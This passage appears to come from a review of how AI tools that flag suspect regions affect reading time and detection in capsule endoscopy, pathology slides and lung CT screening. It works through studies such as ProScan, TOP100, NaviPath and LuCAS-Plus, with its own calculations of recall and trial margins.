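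Mean reading time for the small bowel fell from 33.7 minutes to 3.8. The average number of frames fell 24-fold, from 28,810 to 1,199, but reading time fell only ninefold because the second readers watched more slowly, at two to five frames a second. They recorded at least one lesion that might explain the bleeding in 98 patients, against 83 for the conventional readers. They also recorded 320 of the 364 individual lesions, while the conventional readers recorded 236.

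ProScan left out two of the 364 lesions, a haemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels) and a red spot. The second readers overlooked another 42 that were in the frames they watched. But the 364 are simply the lesions that at least one of the two readings recorded. The 128 that only the second readers recorded had to be in the selected frames, so they reveal nothing about what ProScan leaves out. The 236 that conventional readers found without its help are a fairer test:

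s = 234 / 236 = 0.99

f = 192 / 234 = 0.82

On this basis, flagged-only reading has a recall of 81%. In the reverse comparison, conventional readers found 192 of the 320 lesions (60%) that the second readers recorded. Neither figure accounts for lesions that both readings missed.

Spada and colleagues graded lesions by their potential to bleed. Most of the extra lesions found with AI had uncertain potential, a group that includes red spots, which gastroenterologists now consider clinically irrelevant. Of the 123 lesions with high potential, AI-assisted readers found 108 and conventional readers found 98. AI-assisted readers found at least one such lesion in 58 patients, compared with 55 for conventional readers. That difference was too small to rule out AI-assisted reading being worse by more than one percentage point. The manufacturer supplied the capsule system, and several authors had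 received fees or travel support from it.

Other studies of this kind also found that AI saves time. Cortegoso Valdivia, Fantasia and colleagues (2025), in *Conventional small-bowel capsule endoscopy reading vs proprietary artificial intelligence auxiliary systems*, pooled six studies of two commercial systems. The AI cut the number of frames 24- to 51-fold, and mean reading time fell from 56.7 minutes to 4.7. Conventional readers found lesions in 75% to 89% of the patients who had them, and AI-assisted readers did so in 93% to 100%. A later international study by Saraiva and colleagues, summarised in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), reported a detection rate of 96.1% with AI and 76.3% with conventional reading, and a mean reading time of 203 seconds with AI.

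Most of the studies in the meta-analysis built their reference list as Spada and colleagues did, with experts settling the disagreements between two readings. In Park and colleagues' study, professors drew up the list from the full recordings before anyone read them with AI. The AI did much worse in that study, keeping 32% of the frames and 702 of the 860 lesions, so s was 0.82. The network was older and the list included many minor lesions, so ProScan may well be better. Still, a value of s close to 1 is less reliable when the reference list comes partly from reading the AI's own selection. Even with s at 0.82, the experienced readers recorded 73% of the lesions with the AI's selection, more than twice as many as without it.

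### Boxes drawn on the whole video

Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, tested AI marking on videos that readers still watched in full. Their open-source network, SEE-AI, draws a box around anything suspicious but removes no frames. Two gastroenterologists each read all 249 recordings from six Japanese hospitals, one with the boxes and the other without, and swapped roles halfway through the set.

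Readers detected 1,532 of 1,550 lesions (98.8%) with the boxes and 1,339 (86.4%) without them. Mean reading time fell from 17.9 minutes to 13.7 with the boxes. The network drew an average of 1,470 boxes per recording, and 63.4% of them contained no lesion. The researchers had deliberately set a low threshold to avoid missing lesions, and the readers apparently dismissed most of the false boxes quickly. Less experienced readers might find the false boxes harder to dismiss.

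Every lesion the readers recorded with the boxes on was inside a box, so watching the unflagged frames added no lesions. A typical video had about 10,000 frames, so the boxes appeared in at most about 15% of them. A reader could have recorded the same lesions from those frames alone, although the frames on either side of a box help in judging it.

Miyazono and colleagues nevertheless argue that clinicians must keep watching the unflagged frames, because the AI misses some lesions. But their readers may not have watched those frames very attentively. The boxes seem to have saved time by directing the readers' attention, which implies that they paid less attention to the rest of the video. The AI-assisted readers missed 18 lesions that the conventional readers found. Any of these without a box was visible to a person, but the AI-assisted readers missed it despite watching the whole video, so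 u, as defined earlier, was zero for those lesions.

Two more studies fall between these designs. Mushtaq and colleagues' AI Scan system cut the average number of frames from 96,700 to 15,364, and Park and colleagues' network kept about a third of the frames.

| Study | Frames left to watch | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spada and colleagues | 1 in 24 | 33.7 | 3.8 | 89% |
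| Mushtaq and colleagues | 1 in 6 | 38.1 | 18.3 | 52% |
| Park and colleagues, experienced readers | 1 in 3 | 53 | 37 | 30% |
| Miyazono and colleagues | all | 17.9 | 13.7 | 23% |

The capsules, software and readers all differed between studies, so the comparison is loose, but readers saved steadily less time as more frames remained. Miyazono and colleagues' readers were also already quick, which left them less time to save. That explains only a little of the gap, since cutting their 17.9 minutes to 3.8 would still have saved 79%. Nearly all of the large savings come from skipping frames entirely.

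AI Scan's detection results suggest that a moderate cut can work well. Its readers missed the explanation for the symptoms in 4.7% of the 128 patients, against 14.8% without AI. (The paper also gives conventional reading a sensitivity of 96.5%, which contradicts that miss rate. It may have swapped the figure with the specificity, 85.3%.)

### Lesions that appear in many frames

SEE-AI drew 134,061 correct boxes on 1,550 lesions, or about 86 per lesion, though the number varies widely because blood can stay in view for a long time. Because a lesion can appear in many frames, a frame-selecting AI can miss it in most of them and still bring it to the reader's attention by flagging one. A bubble or a bad angle can make the AI miss a lesion in many consecutive frames, but a lesion in view for 50 frames is much less likely to be missed altogether than one in view for two.

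Readers are also less likely to miss every lesion when a patient has several, as with lymph-node deposits. In Spada and colleagues' trial, AI-assisted readers found 88% of lesions and at least one lesion in 93% of the patients who had any. Conventional readers found 65% of lesions and at least one in 79% of such patients. A patient with a single small lesion that the camera passed quickly has neither advantage.

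### A fixed number of frames

TOP100, a tool in the software for Medtronic's PillCam capsule, displays the 100 frames most likely to show a lesion after the reader marks where the small bowel begins and ends. Giordano, Escapa and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-aided capsule endoscopy (TOP100)*, tested it on 111 patients with recent visible bleeding. The median reading time was 1.9 minutes, against 23 for the whole video. Reading with TOP100 identified 76 of the 84 patients with a lesion likely to bleed, including all 12 with active bleeding and 44 of 45 with angioectasias. It identified a smaller share of patients with ulcers (13 of 17) and varices, or swollen veins (4 of 6). Giordano and colleagues think the tool is mainly suited to red lesions.

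A 100-frame quota is most likely to miss the lesion in a patient who has only one small one. If the video has 10,000 frames, at least one frame showing the lesion must score in the top 1%. With 50,000 frames it must score in the top 0.2%, so the threshold is stricter when the capsule passes through the bowel more slowly. Giordano and colleagues' data are consistent with this. The median passage took 344 minutes when TOP100 and conventional reading disagreed and 262 when they agreed, although the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for how clean the bowel was. A stretch of bleeding that fills several hundred frames could also take all 100 places, leaving none for a small tumour further along.

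A threshold avoids this competition but makes the reading time unpredictable. Park and colleagues' network kept every frame that scored above 0.8. It kept 125 of 6,578 frames for one patient with mild inflammation, and 33,355 of 34,600 for one with bleeding, which saves almost no reading time. A quota makes the reading time predictable, but the department doesn't know how much each reading will miss.

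TOP100 did much worse in a larger and more varied group. Devanand, Caranfil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of the TOP100 Tool*, applied it to 1,374 examinations in Sheffield, about half of them for known or suspected inflammatory bowel disease. Conventional reading gave a diagnosis in 36.0% and TOP100 in 27.5%. Against the conventional reports, TOP100's sensitivity was 64% for active bleeding, 58% for angioectasias, 55% for ulcers and 20% for tumours and polyps. In patients examined for polyps or a suspected mass, TOP100 gave a diagnosis half as often as conventional reading (28% against 56%). Different people did the two readings and no panel settled their disagreements, so some of the gap may come from differences between readers.

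Giordano and colleagues recommend a full conventional reading whenever TOP100 shows nothing. This reverses the rule for cervical slides, where an abnormal field triggers the full search. The recommendation protects patients whose only lesion is outside the 100 frames, but the time saved depends on how many patients have a lesion. In their group, 35 of 111 patients would need the second reading, and the average reading time would be about 9 minutes, a 60% reduction. If reading times were the same in Sheffield, where TOP100 gave no diagnosis in 72.5% of examinations, the average would be nearly 19 minutes, a cut of about a fifth.

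Other fast modes have a mixed record. Al-Juhani, Alzaki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Capsule Endoscopy for Obscure Small-Bowel Bleeding*, reviewed eight comparisons with conventional reading. Omni Mode, from Olympus, removes frames that largely repeat their neighbours, so it should be less likely than a ranking to leave out a small isolated lesion. It cut reading time from 42.5 minutes to 17.9 without loss of accuracy. An early version of Express View, from IntroMedic, halved the time from about 40 minutes, but its sensitivity was 11 points below that of conventional reading. A later version did better in *New Generation Express View*, a study of 126 patients, where the median time fell from 71 minutes to 13. Sensitivity was 86% when the researchers took the conventional reading as correct, and 97% after they had reviewed the disagreements.

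### What a five-point margin allows

Some capsules photograph the colon instead, as an alternative to colonoscopy for finding polyps and cancer. *Expected Values of Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy* (Triantafyllou, Tziatzios and colleagues, 2026) gives an international consortium's targets for AI in this setting. The consortium thinks AI should cut reading time by at least 50%, with lesion detection no more than five percentage points below that of conventional reading. Its longer-term goal is an 85% cut with no loss of detection. The consortium presents these figures as research benchmarks and warns against treating them as requirements for clinical use.

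Boxes on a full video would probably fail the time criterion. SEE-AI cut reading time by 23%, although its readers detected more lesions. TOP100 would easily meet the criterion, but in Sheffield its diagnostic yield was 8.5 points lower. Both studies were of the small bowel, so they are only a rough guide to the colon.

A five-point loss in sensitivity can be large or modest, depending on the starting point. Reviews cited in the statement put the sensitivity of colon capsules for polyps of 10 mm or more at 84% to 94%. If conventional reading detects 90% of these polyps, it misses 100 in every 1,000, and a five-point loss raises the misses by half, to 150. If it detects 95%, the same loss doubles the misses, from 50 to 100.

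A trial has to show more than an observed loss below five points, because the whole confidence interval must stay within the margin. When two readings cover the same polyps, the interval extends on either side of the observed difference by roughly

1.96 × √(q / n)

where n is the number of polyps and q is the share that only one of the readings detects. Suppose q is 0.20. With 300 polyps, the interval extends 5.1 points each way, and the AI fails even if both readings detect exactly the same number. With 2,000 polyps it extends two points, and an AI that detects three points fewer passes. A large trial could therefore approve a real loss, while a small one could reject an AI that loses nothing.

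An overall margin can also hide which polyps the AI misses. If large polyps make up a tenth of the total, the AI could miss half of them, match conventional reading on the rest and lose only five percentage points overall. TOP100 showed a difference of this size between lesion types, with 64% sensitivity for bleeding and 20% for tumours. The statement partly addresses this by calling separately for at least 90% sensitivity for cancer and for polyps of 6 mm or more. It also notes that researchers have tested many colon systems on selected still images, which may make them look better than they would on full videos.

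### Outcomes for patients

None of the eight studies that Al-Juhani and colleagues reviewed measured whether AI-assisted reading led to earlier treatment, fewer transfusions, less rebleeding or lower costs. Giordano and colleagues expect a two-minute reading to help doctors treat bleeding patients sooner, which is plausible but untested. Mushtaq and colleagues came closest to measuring an outcome that matters to patients. They reported the share of patients whose findings explained their symptoms, which was 46.7% with conventional reading, 52.1% with AI and 52.9% for the two experts.

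Possible harms are also unmeasured. Spada and colleagues did not routinely follow up with deep enteroscopy, in which a doctor passes a long endoscope into the small bowel, so they could not confirm which of the extra lesions were real or had caused the bleeding. Some patients might have an invasive procedure for a harmless red spot that a conventional reader would have passed over.

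## Tissue slides: two tools that guide pathologists to suspect areas

A capsule video shows the reader every frame, at least briefly, but a pathologist reading a scanned tissue slide chooses which areas to view. The slide first appears shrunk to fit the screen, and the pathologist zooms in on one spot, pans around, then zooms out and picks another. Nothing on the screen warns pathologists if they have never viewed a piece of tissue at a useful magnification.

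### What pathologists look at without AI

In *PathoGaze1.0*, Thai, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded this search. Eleven pathologists at Ohio State University read slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients while an eye tracker followed their gaze and the software logged every zoom and drag. In the first experiment, ten of them read the same 60 slides, 45 of which contained tumour. A year later, nine pathologists, eight of them from the first round, each read their own sample of 60 slides from a pool of 397. Neither experiment had a time limit.

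The 1,140 readings took 18.7 hours, about a minute each, and the pathologist's gaze came to rest about 150 times per reading. A slide can cover more than a thousand screenfuls at full magnification, so the pathologists could have seen only a small part of the tissue close up.

In both experiments, the pathologists correctly diagnosed 95% of the slides with a deposit wider than 2 mm. On slides with a micrometastasis, which measures between 0.2 and 2 mm, they were right 41% of the time in the first experiment and 49% in the second. They almost never reported tumour on a tumour-free slide. Pathologists at every level of experience missed small deposits. When the same pathologist reread a slide a year later, the diagnosis changed in 13 of 70 cases.

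Thai, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Sources of Error in Visual Search of Whole Slide Images*, studied why the ten pathologists missed tumours. On average, the pathologists missed the tumour on 46% of the slides that had one, with individual rates from 18% to 73%. (The published dataset implies a lower average, about 41%, perhaps because it counts every verdict of "atypical" as correct.) In 67.5% of the misses, the pathologist's gaze never landed on the tumour. In 11.7% it landed there only briefly, and in 20.4% the pathologist studied the tumour and judged it benign.

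So the pathologists looked at the tumour on about 69% of the slides that had one, and recognised it on about 78% of those. Multiplying the two gives their recall of 54%, as s × f gives the recall of flagged-only reading. If an AI chose the places to look and recognition stayed at 78%, the AI would need a sensitivity of only 0.69 to match their recall.

The 78% recognition rate might fall, because the tumours that nobody looked at were probably smaller and harder to recognise than the rest. The eye tracker was also off by a degree or more on average, about 50 pixels on the screen. On a shrunken slide, that error is enough to record a glance at a tiny deposit as a glance beside it. The pathologists also had none of the antibody stains that hospitals use to double-check a node, so a clinic would miss fewer tumours than they did. Still, incomplete search accounts for about two-thirds of the misses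 here, compared with a little over a third in breast X-rays, so directing the reader's eyes should help more on tissue slides.

Searching a slide more thoroughly is a less reliable remedy. One pathologist found a 0.81 mm deposit after 175 views of the slide, but missed a 0.28 mm deposit on another slide after 135 views. Longer viewing was associated with higher accuracy among qualified pathologists but lower accuracy among residents (doctors still in training), perhaps because residents spent longer on the slides that confused them.

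### Rapid Assisted Visual Search

Martin Lindvall, who works for the medical technology company Sectra, developed Rapid Assisted Visual Search with colleagues during a doctorate at Linköping University. They chose lymph nodes from colon cancer operations because pathologists had told them the task was fairly easy but tedious. Pathologists are also fast at it, which leaves little time to save. If a full search takes a minute, as it did in Ohio, checking six flagged regions at five seconds each saves 30 seconds. Searching the whole slide and checking the flags separately would take 90 seconds, longer than searching without AI.

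The tool works as described earlier, and a node counts as clear if none of the areas the AI suggests contains tumour. In *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trace the design to rapid serial visual presentation, which shows images in quick succession in one place so that the viewer's eyes don't have to move. The pathologist can adjust the sensitivity to see more or fewer areas.

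In *Rapid Assisted Visual Search*, Lindvall and Lundström (2021) tested the tool with six pathologists, who worked faster and to the same standard as before. According to Linköping University, most users at first look at the AI's suggestions but ignore them, then use them more as their confidence grows. Lindvall sees the option to ignore the AI and search everything as both a safety barrier and a way to build trust.

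How much protection this gives depends on what pathologists can learn while they are still checking everything. Suppose that one node in five holds tumour and that the detector misses one tumour in 20. The first 100 nodes then include 20 with tumour. A pathologist notices a miss only by finding that tumour unaided, and may do so for half of the missed tumours. The chance of noticing no misses in those 100 nodes is then 60%, so most pathologists would come to trust the detector without having seen it miss a tumour, although they would have seen plenty of false flags.

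The tool's ability to learn from use has the same gap. A pathologist reviews every suggested area, so each verdict can serve as a training example. But a pathologist who looks only at those areas can correct only false flags. Examples of missed tumour can come only from pathologists who find it outside the suggested areas.

### Between accepting the suggestions and searching everything

An earlier paper, *Verification Staircase* (Lindvall and Molin, 2020), explains the reasoning behind this kind of design. Detectors tend to do well on most cases and fail almost completely on a few, so a careful user wants to know how the AI did on each case. A user who can only accept or reject the AI's result has to do every case by hand to check it, which saves no time. Lindvall and Molin call this a verification cliff. They propose several levels of support between accepting the result and doing the case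 by hand, so that a user who doubts the result can move to a level that takes more work but still less than starting over.

Lindvall and Molin built one such tool for a counting task. Some tumour cells carry a protein that hides them from the immune system, and the percentage of cells that carry it determines whether a patient should receive an expensive drug. The tool's top level shows this percentage. The level below shows a gallery of sampled cells, and the percentage updates immediately when the pathologist drags cells to re-sort them. In early tests, some patients' percentages were so close to a treatment threshold that the pathologist had to check an overwhelming number of cells and went back to manual counting. Lindvall and Molin therefore added a level that groups similar cells and lets the pathologist correct a whole group at once. Three pathologists who tried it at first wanted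 to inspect individual cells, and said they would need time alone with the tool to learn what mistakes it makes.

In a lymph-node search, the sensitivity control can serve as the middle step, since raising it extends the search to regions that scored just below the threshold. In the counting tool, a modest sample of cells shows the pathologist roughly how often the AI is wrong, but a missed deposit in a lymph node leaves no trace in the areas the AI suggested. The pathologist therefore has to use other signs to decide whether to step down. One is poor staining. Another is a run of flags on plainly normal tissue, because a detector that makes these errors on a slide may also be missing deposits there.

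### NaviPath: three sizes of suggestion

Pathologists also search slides for dividing cells, or mitoses, because a tumour with many of them is usually more aggressive. A dividing cell is about a hundredth of a millimetre across. At the magnification needed to recognise one, the view covers 0.16 mm². A slide typically measures 100 mm², so reading all of it would take about 600 views. Gu and colleagues watched six pathology professionals search for mitoses without AI. All six skimmed the slide at low magnification, chose a few promising regions (often where the cells looked most crowded) and then zoomed in.

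Their tool, NaviPath, follows the same steps. It draws boxes about 2.5 mm wide on the overview. Inside each, it draws smaller boxes 0.42 mm wide, the size of one high-magnification view, and within those it marks single cells that may be dividing. Double-clicking a box zooms in on it. The software ranks the larger boxes by three measures: how crowded the cells are, how likely the area looks to contain dividing cells, and how many the AI has counted there. Sliders let the pathologist change the weight of each measure, and a fourth slider sets the sensitivity. Numbered cues along the edge of the screen point towards suggestions that are out of view, and clicking a cue moves the view to its suggestion.

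Fifteen pathology professionals, 13 of them residents, tested NaviPath on slides of breast tumours from dogs. Each read one slide with an ordinary viewer and a different slide with NaviPath, with the order balanced across the group. Gu and colleagues also scored the AI's marks with no human review. Precision in this table is the share of reported cells that were dividing, and all figures are averages.

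| | Ordinary viewer | NaviPath | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40% | 78% | 64% |
| Recall | 18% | 61% | 51% |
| Dividing cells seen per minute | 0.7 | 1.7 | |
| Time per slide | 10 min 27 s | 13 min 8 s | |

The improvements over the ordinary viewer are too large to be due to chance, but the lead over the AI alone could be, because results varied widely between participants.

The recall figures cover only part of each slide. Gu and colleagues scored the AI within the areas each participant visited, and they must have scored the participants in much the same way. With NaviPath, a typical participant opened 27 of the 0.42 mm boxes, less than 5 mm² of tissue, and the rest of the slide very probably held most of the dividing cells. So 61% is closer to f, the share of shown findings that a reader recognises, than to the recall of the whole process. Gu and colleagues didn't measure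 how many dividing cells NaviPath left out of its suggestions.

That matters less for this task than for lymph nodes, because the pathologist is not trying to find every dividing cell. For meningioma, a common brain tumour, the World Health Organization's rule is to count dividing cells in ten consecutive high-magnification views. Four to 19 make the tumour grade II, and 20 or more make it grade III. A good tool therefore has to lead the pathologist to the area with the most dividing cells. Without AI, the areas that participants visited averaged 0.167 dividing cells per view, close to the slides' average of 0.164, so their choice of region was no better than chance. With NaviPath, the areas averaged 1.196. Over ten views, that is about 12 dividing cells instead of fewer than two, enough to move a tumour into grade II under the meningioma rule. On one slide, two of three participants using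 NaviPath visited a piece of tissue that held clusters of dividing cells, while none of the three using the ordinary viewer did.

### Why recall rose and reading time did not fall

Gu and colleagues attribute the gain in recall mainly to a weaker low-prevalence effect, since NaviPath directed users to areas where dividing cells were about seven times as common. That is plausible, but NaviPath also marked individual cells, a simpler explanation that the study can't separate from theirs. Participants rated those marks among its most useful features. The AI's marks alone would have given a recall of 51%, so accepting them could account for most of the rise from 18%. Testing a version with boxes but no cell marks would show how much of the gain comes from prevalence.

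If prevalence is the main cause, AI guidance should help less with lymph nodes. When one node in five holds tumour and the AI flags six areas on each node, about one flag in 30 is real. Tumour is still far more common in the flagged areas than across the whole slide, but NaviPath's users saw more than one dividing cell per view.

Participants took nearly three minutes longer with NaviPath than with the ordinary viewer, though the difference could be due to chance. They reported less mental effort and more confidence in their answers. They dragged the image a median of once per slide, against 95 times with the ordinary viewer, and the time saved on moving around seems to have gone into examining more cells. NaviPath has no rule for when to stop, so pathologists carry on until they are satisfied. With Rapid Assisted Visual Search, a node counts as clear once the pathologist has rejected every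 suggestion. As with capsule videos, readers save a lot of time only when the procedure lets them leave part of the image unread.

Some features fitted real work poorly. The edge cues got the lowest usefulness rating, 4.9 out of 7. One participant pointed out that the guideline asks for ten consecutive views, and a user who jumps between distant boxes can't tell whether the views are consecutive. Users also can't add regions to NaviPath's suggestions, so anyone who distrusts them has to examine the rest of the slide by hand.

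To ease the conflict between speed and completeness, Gu and colleagues suggest that the pathologist could form an impression of the slide first and then use the AI to check it. They also suggest adding an antibody stain, which would give the pathologist evidence that doesn't come from the AI.

### Pathologists' preference for false flags over misses

Most of NaviPath's users turned the sensitivity slider up high. They accepted that many of the extra marks would be wrong, because they could reject those in a few seconds, while a miss can make the diagnosis wrong. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2020) had found the same preference in *xPath*, an earlier study of software for grading meningiomas, a type of brain tumour. The software lists the AI's evidence for each criterion and lets the user approve or decline each item. The 12 pathology professionals in the study graded 17 of 20 cases correctly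 with it and 7 of 12 with an ordinary viewer.

A lower threshold can add many false flags, though. At its standard threshold, NaviPath's detector marks 65 of every 100 dividing cells and adds about 27 false flags. Lowering the threshold until it marks 85 raises the false flags to about 308, or 14 more for each extra dividing cell marked. The lower threshold helps only if the share of real flags the reader recognises falls by less than a quarter. That isn't guaranteed when more than three-quarters of the flags are false.

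False flags can also harm patients as well as waste time. A pathologist who accepts too many when counting dividing cells will grade the tumour too high, and the patient may be treated unnecessarily. This risk seems lower in lymph nodes, where the Ohio pathologists almost never mistook normal tissue for tumour. A high sensitivity setting therefore suits the search for metastases better than it suits counting dividing cells.

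The participants usually chose settings for the three measures at the start and left them alone, partly because moving a slider sometimes changed nothing they could see. One asked for default values because adjusting the measures across hundreds of slides would be a lot of work. Whoever picks the defaults in a busy department will therefore largely determine how much the AI misses.

### Shorter reading and fewer stains

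Larger studies have tested AI marks on lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. In *Artificial Intelligence Helps Pathologists Increase Diagnostic Accuracy and Efficiency* (2024), three pathologists read 167 slides with and without an AI that highlights suspicious areas, waiting at least three weeks between readings. The researchers deliberately included many difficult slides, and 69 of the 167 contained metastases. With the AI, average reading time fell from 129 seconds to 58. Two of the three pathologists detected significantly more metastases with it, and their sensitivity rose from 74.5% to 93.5%. Paige, which makes the software, designed the study.

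The pathologists could still see the whole slide, yet their time fell by 55%. That is more than the 23% saved by boxes on a full capsule video and less than the 89% saved by watching only the selected frames. They also sped up on slides without tumour, where time can fall only if the pathologist searches less or faster. They must therefore have given some of the tissue outside the highlights less attention than before.

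In an earlier experiment, *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes*, six pathologists read 70 slides. Their sensitivity for micrometastases was 91% with the AI's outlines and 83% without. The Ohio pathologists got fewer than half of such slides right, so unaided sensitivity varies widely with the slides and the readers, and the measured benefit of a tool varies with it.

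The Utrecht trial, run in routine care at the Dutch university hospital UMC Utrecht, compared the usual procedure with AI assistance on 190 specimens of sentinel nodes, the first nodes that cancer cells reach when they leave the breast. Usually, a pathologist who finds no tumour on the ordinary slides orders further slices with an antibody stain that makes tumour cells stand out. Each stained slice costs about €25, and a node needs at least five. In the AI group, software from the company Visiopharm outlined anything that didn't belong in a lymph node in red, orange or yellow, depending on how suspicious it looked, and the pathologists looked specifically at the outlined areas.

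The pathologists in the AI group needed less time, and the hospital saved €3,000 on stains. At €25 a slice, that is 120 slices, enough for 24 nodes at the minimum of five slices each. The saving came from nodes with tumour, which didn't need the stain when an outline led the pathologist straight to a metastasis. When the pathologist found nothing, the laboratory still stained the node, and UMC Utrecht reports that these checks confirmed the AI's work.

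The procedure resembles the advice for the TOP100 capsule tool, where a reading that finds nothing leads to a second, fuller examination. But the second examination of a capsule video depends on the same tired reader, whereas the antibody stain reveals tumour cells that both the AI and the pathologist missed. Staining also limits the savings, because where most nodes are tumour-free, they account for most of the staining cost. A hospital that stopped staining nodes that the AI and the pathologist had both cleared would save far more, but it would lose the only step that could reveal a shared miss.

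Utrecht's pathologists now use the AI as standard practice for breast cancer. *Head-to-head comparison of two artificial intelligence tools for detecting lymph-node metastases* examines whether such tools work as well on nodes from other cancers.

### How many slides it takes to see a rare miss

If a detector misses nothing on n slides with tumour, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The Paige study had 69 tumour slides, so even with a perfect score the true miss rate could have been about 4%. For Utrecht, suppose that half of the 190 specimens went through the AI and that a quarter of those, about 24, held tumour. With no misses among them, the true rate could still be up to 12%. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 slides with tumour and no misses. If one node in five holds tumour, a hospital would have to check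 about 1,500 nodes.

Small studies can still measure time, effort and large changes in what readers recognise. NaviPath's effect on recall was clear with 15 people, and three readers are enough to show that a tool halves reading time. A finding that six pathologists maintained their quality is weaker evidence, because it rules out a large loss but not a loss of two or three tumours in 100.

Recruiting more pathologists gives a better estimate of f, but only adding slides gives a better estimate of s. In the Paige study, three pathologists each read the same 69 tumour slides with the AI. That produced 207 readings but only 69 tests of whether the detector would miss a tumour. NaviPath's 15 participants shared six test slides, all from the same kind of tumour as the detector's training images.

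## CT scans: the same AI used before, during or after the radiologist's search

A chest CT scan is a stack of several hundred cross-sections. The radiologist scrolls through it looking for nodules, small round spots that are usually harmless but can be an early lung cancer. Several countries offer these scans as screening to people at high risk, mostly long-term smokers. NaviPath and Rapid Assisted Visual Search each have their own workflow, but a nodule detector can run before the radiologist opens a scan, during the search or after it. Researchers can therefore test the same AI at each of these points and compare the results.

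### One detector, three reading orders

Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital compared three uses of the same AI on scans of 366 people, all but eight of them men, from a 2017 screening trial. One of five radiologists read each scan twice, once with marks from a commercial detector, LuCAS-Plus, and once without. Lee and colleagues used these readings to simulate the three uses. In full reading with marks, the radiologist read every scan with the AI on. In backup reading, a form of second-look reading, the radiologist read every scan unaided and read it again if the AI had put it in a higher risk category. In pre-screening, the radiologist opened only the scans on which the AI had found something. Hall (2025), in *What is the Best Use of AI in CT Lung Cancer Screening?*, and AuntMinnie's *How can AI best help in LDCT lung cancer screening?* describe the study.

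The mean reading time without AI was 164 seconds. The table shows the sensitivity of the whole process for nodules in category 3 or higher on Lung-RADS, an American scale. These nodules need attention before the next yearly scan.

| Use of the AI | Mean seconds per exam | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Full reading with marks | 161 | 64.8% |
| Backup | 225 | 66.4% |
| Pre-screening | 143 | 62.9% |

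Radiologists were three seconds faster when they saw the marks during the search, but the difference could be due to chance. They recorded more nodules per scan with the marks on, and assessing the extra nodules may have taken up any time they saved on searching.

The backup was slow because the AI gave a higher category than the radiologist on 38.8% of scans. A second reading of 161 seconds on each of those scans adds 62 seconds to the average, almost exactly the increase Lee and colleagues report. So the simulation seems to have counted a complete second reading each time. A radiologist in a clinic could go straight to the disputed nodule. If that took 30 seconds, the mean would be about 176 seconds instead of 225.

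Pre-screening saved the most time, but only 21 seconds per exam, or 13%. If the AI clears a share k of the exams, then:

mean time with pre-screening = (1 − k) × mean time for the exams still read

Lee and colleagues' AI cleared 15.3% of the exams, so it could hardly have saved more than that share of the reading time. It saved slightly less because the cleared exams were quick to read. They had taken between 118 and 137 seconds each, depending on whether the simulation used readings with or without AI for the remaining exams. An AI has to clear more than half of the exams to halve the reading time in this way.

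LuCAS-Plus cleared so few scans because lung nodules are common and any nodule it detected apparently counted as a positive result. It also gives no probability that a mark is a real nodule or that a nodule is cancer, so there was no score for setting a stricter threshold. It does measure nodules, though, and a rule based on size can clear far more scans, as in the British studies described below.

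Pre-screening also had the highest specificity (90.3%) and the lowest call-back rate (20.8%), because radiologists can't raise false alarms on scans they don't read. Largely for this reason, it was the only use of the AI to beat unaided reading on net benefit, a measure that weighs correct alarms against false ones. None of the three uses identified more people with lung cancer, but few participants had it. Pre-screening was slightly less sensitive than the other two uses, though this difference is also uncertain with so few scans.

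### A randomised trial that saved no time

Simulations leave out the habits and software of a working department. A randomised trial by another group at the same hospital, published in March 2026, tested reading the full scan with AI marks in daily practice. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals*, by Hwang, Lee and colleagues, covers 911 people who had paid for a chest scan as part of a health check. Ten chest radiologists read the scans, using a commercial nodule detector for 447 people and not for the other 464.

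| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean seconds per exam | 172 | 187 |
| Exams with any reported nodule | 32.6% | 52.9% |
| Exams with a nodule in category 3 or 4 | 10.3% | 16.9% |
| Exams with advice to have a follow-up scan | 7.4% | 15.3% |

The 15-second difference in reading time could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that the AI slowed the radiologists down, but it does make a large time saving unlikely. The differences in nodules and follow-up scans were too large to be explained by chance. Yee's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time* gives the researchers' two explanations for the lack of time savings. The AI fitted awkwardly into the hospital's image software, and radiologists may look harder when the AI's output directly affects a patient's care.

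The measured reading time also excludes the time spent reading follow-up scans. With AI, radiologists advised about eight more of these scans per 100 people. If each takes three minutes to read, that adds an average of about 14 seconds per original exam, nearly as much as the measured difference in reading time.

Nobody in either group had been diagnosed with lung cancer after a median follow-up of about seven months, which is too short to rule out slow-growing cancer in some of the extra nodules. But most of them are probably harmless, because people who book their own health check are at lower risk than the smokers in a screening programme.

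Hwang and colleagues' results for nodules agree with earlier work on screening. In *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues (2024) reviewed 11 studies with 19,770 participants and found that AI-assisted reading was more sensitive and less specific than unaided reading. They estimate that, if one person in 200 has cancer, AI would detect 150 to 750 more cancers per million people screened and send another 59,700 to 79,600 people without cancer for unnecessary repeat scans. That is about 80 to 530 people unnecessarily rescanned for each extra cancer detected.

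The reviewed studies found AI-assisted reading faster, but the trial did not. Most of the reviewed studies were laboratory studies, and Geppert and colleagues judged all 11 to be at high risk of bias. In the survey *Impact of lung cancer screening on the workload of radiology professionals*, 17 of 34 respondents working in lung screening said that AI had not changed their workload, and 11 said that it had reduced it.

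### Two search orders in older studies

Singh, Gunda and colleagues' *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (October 2026) tried to measure how much time each search order adds or saves, in a meta-analysis of seven studies of lung nodules on CT. In the three studies pooled for second-look reading, the AI added 78 seconds on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 58 seconds saved to 213 seconds added. In the two pooled for reading with marks visible from the start, it saved 11 seconds on average, with an interval from 499 seconds saved to 476 added.

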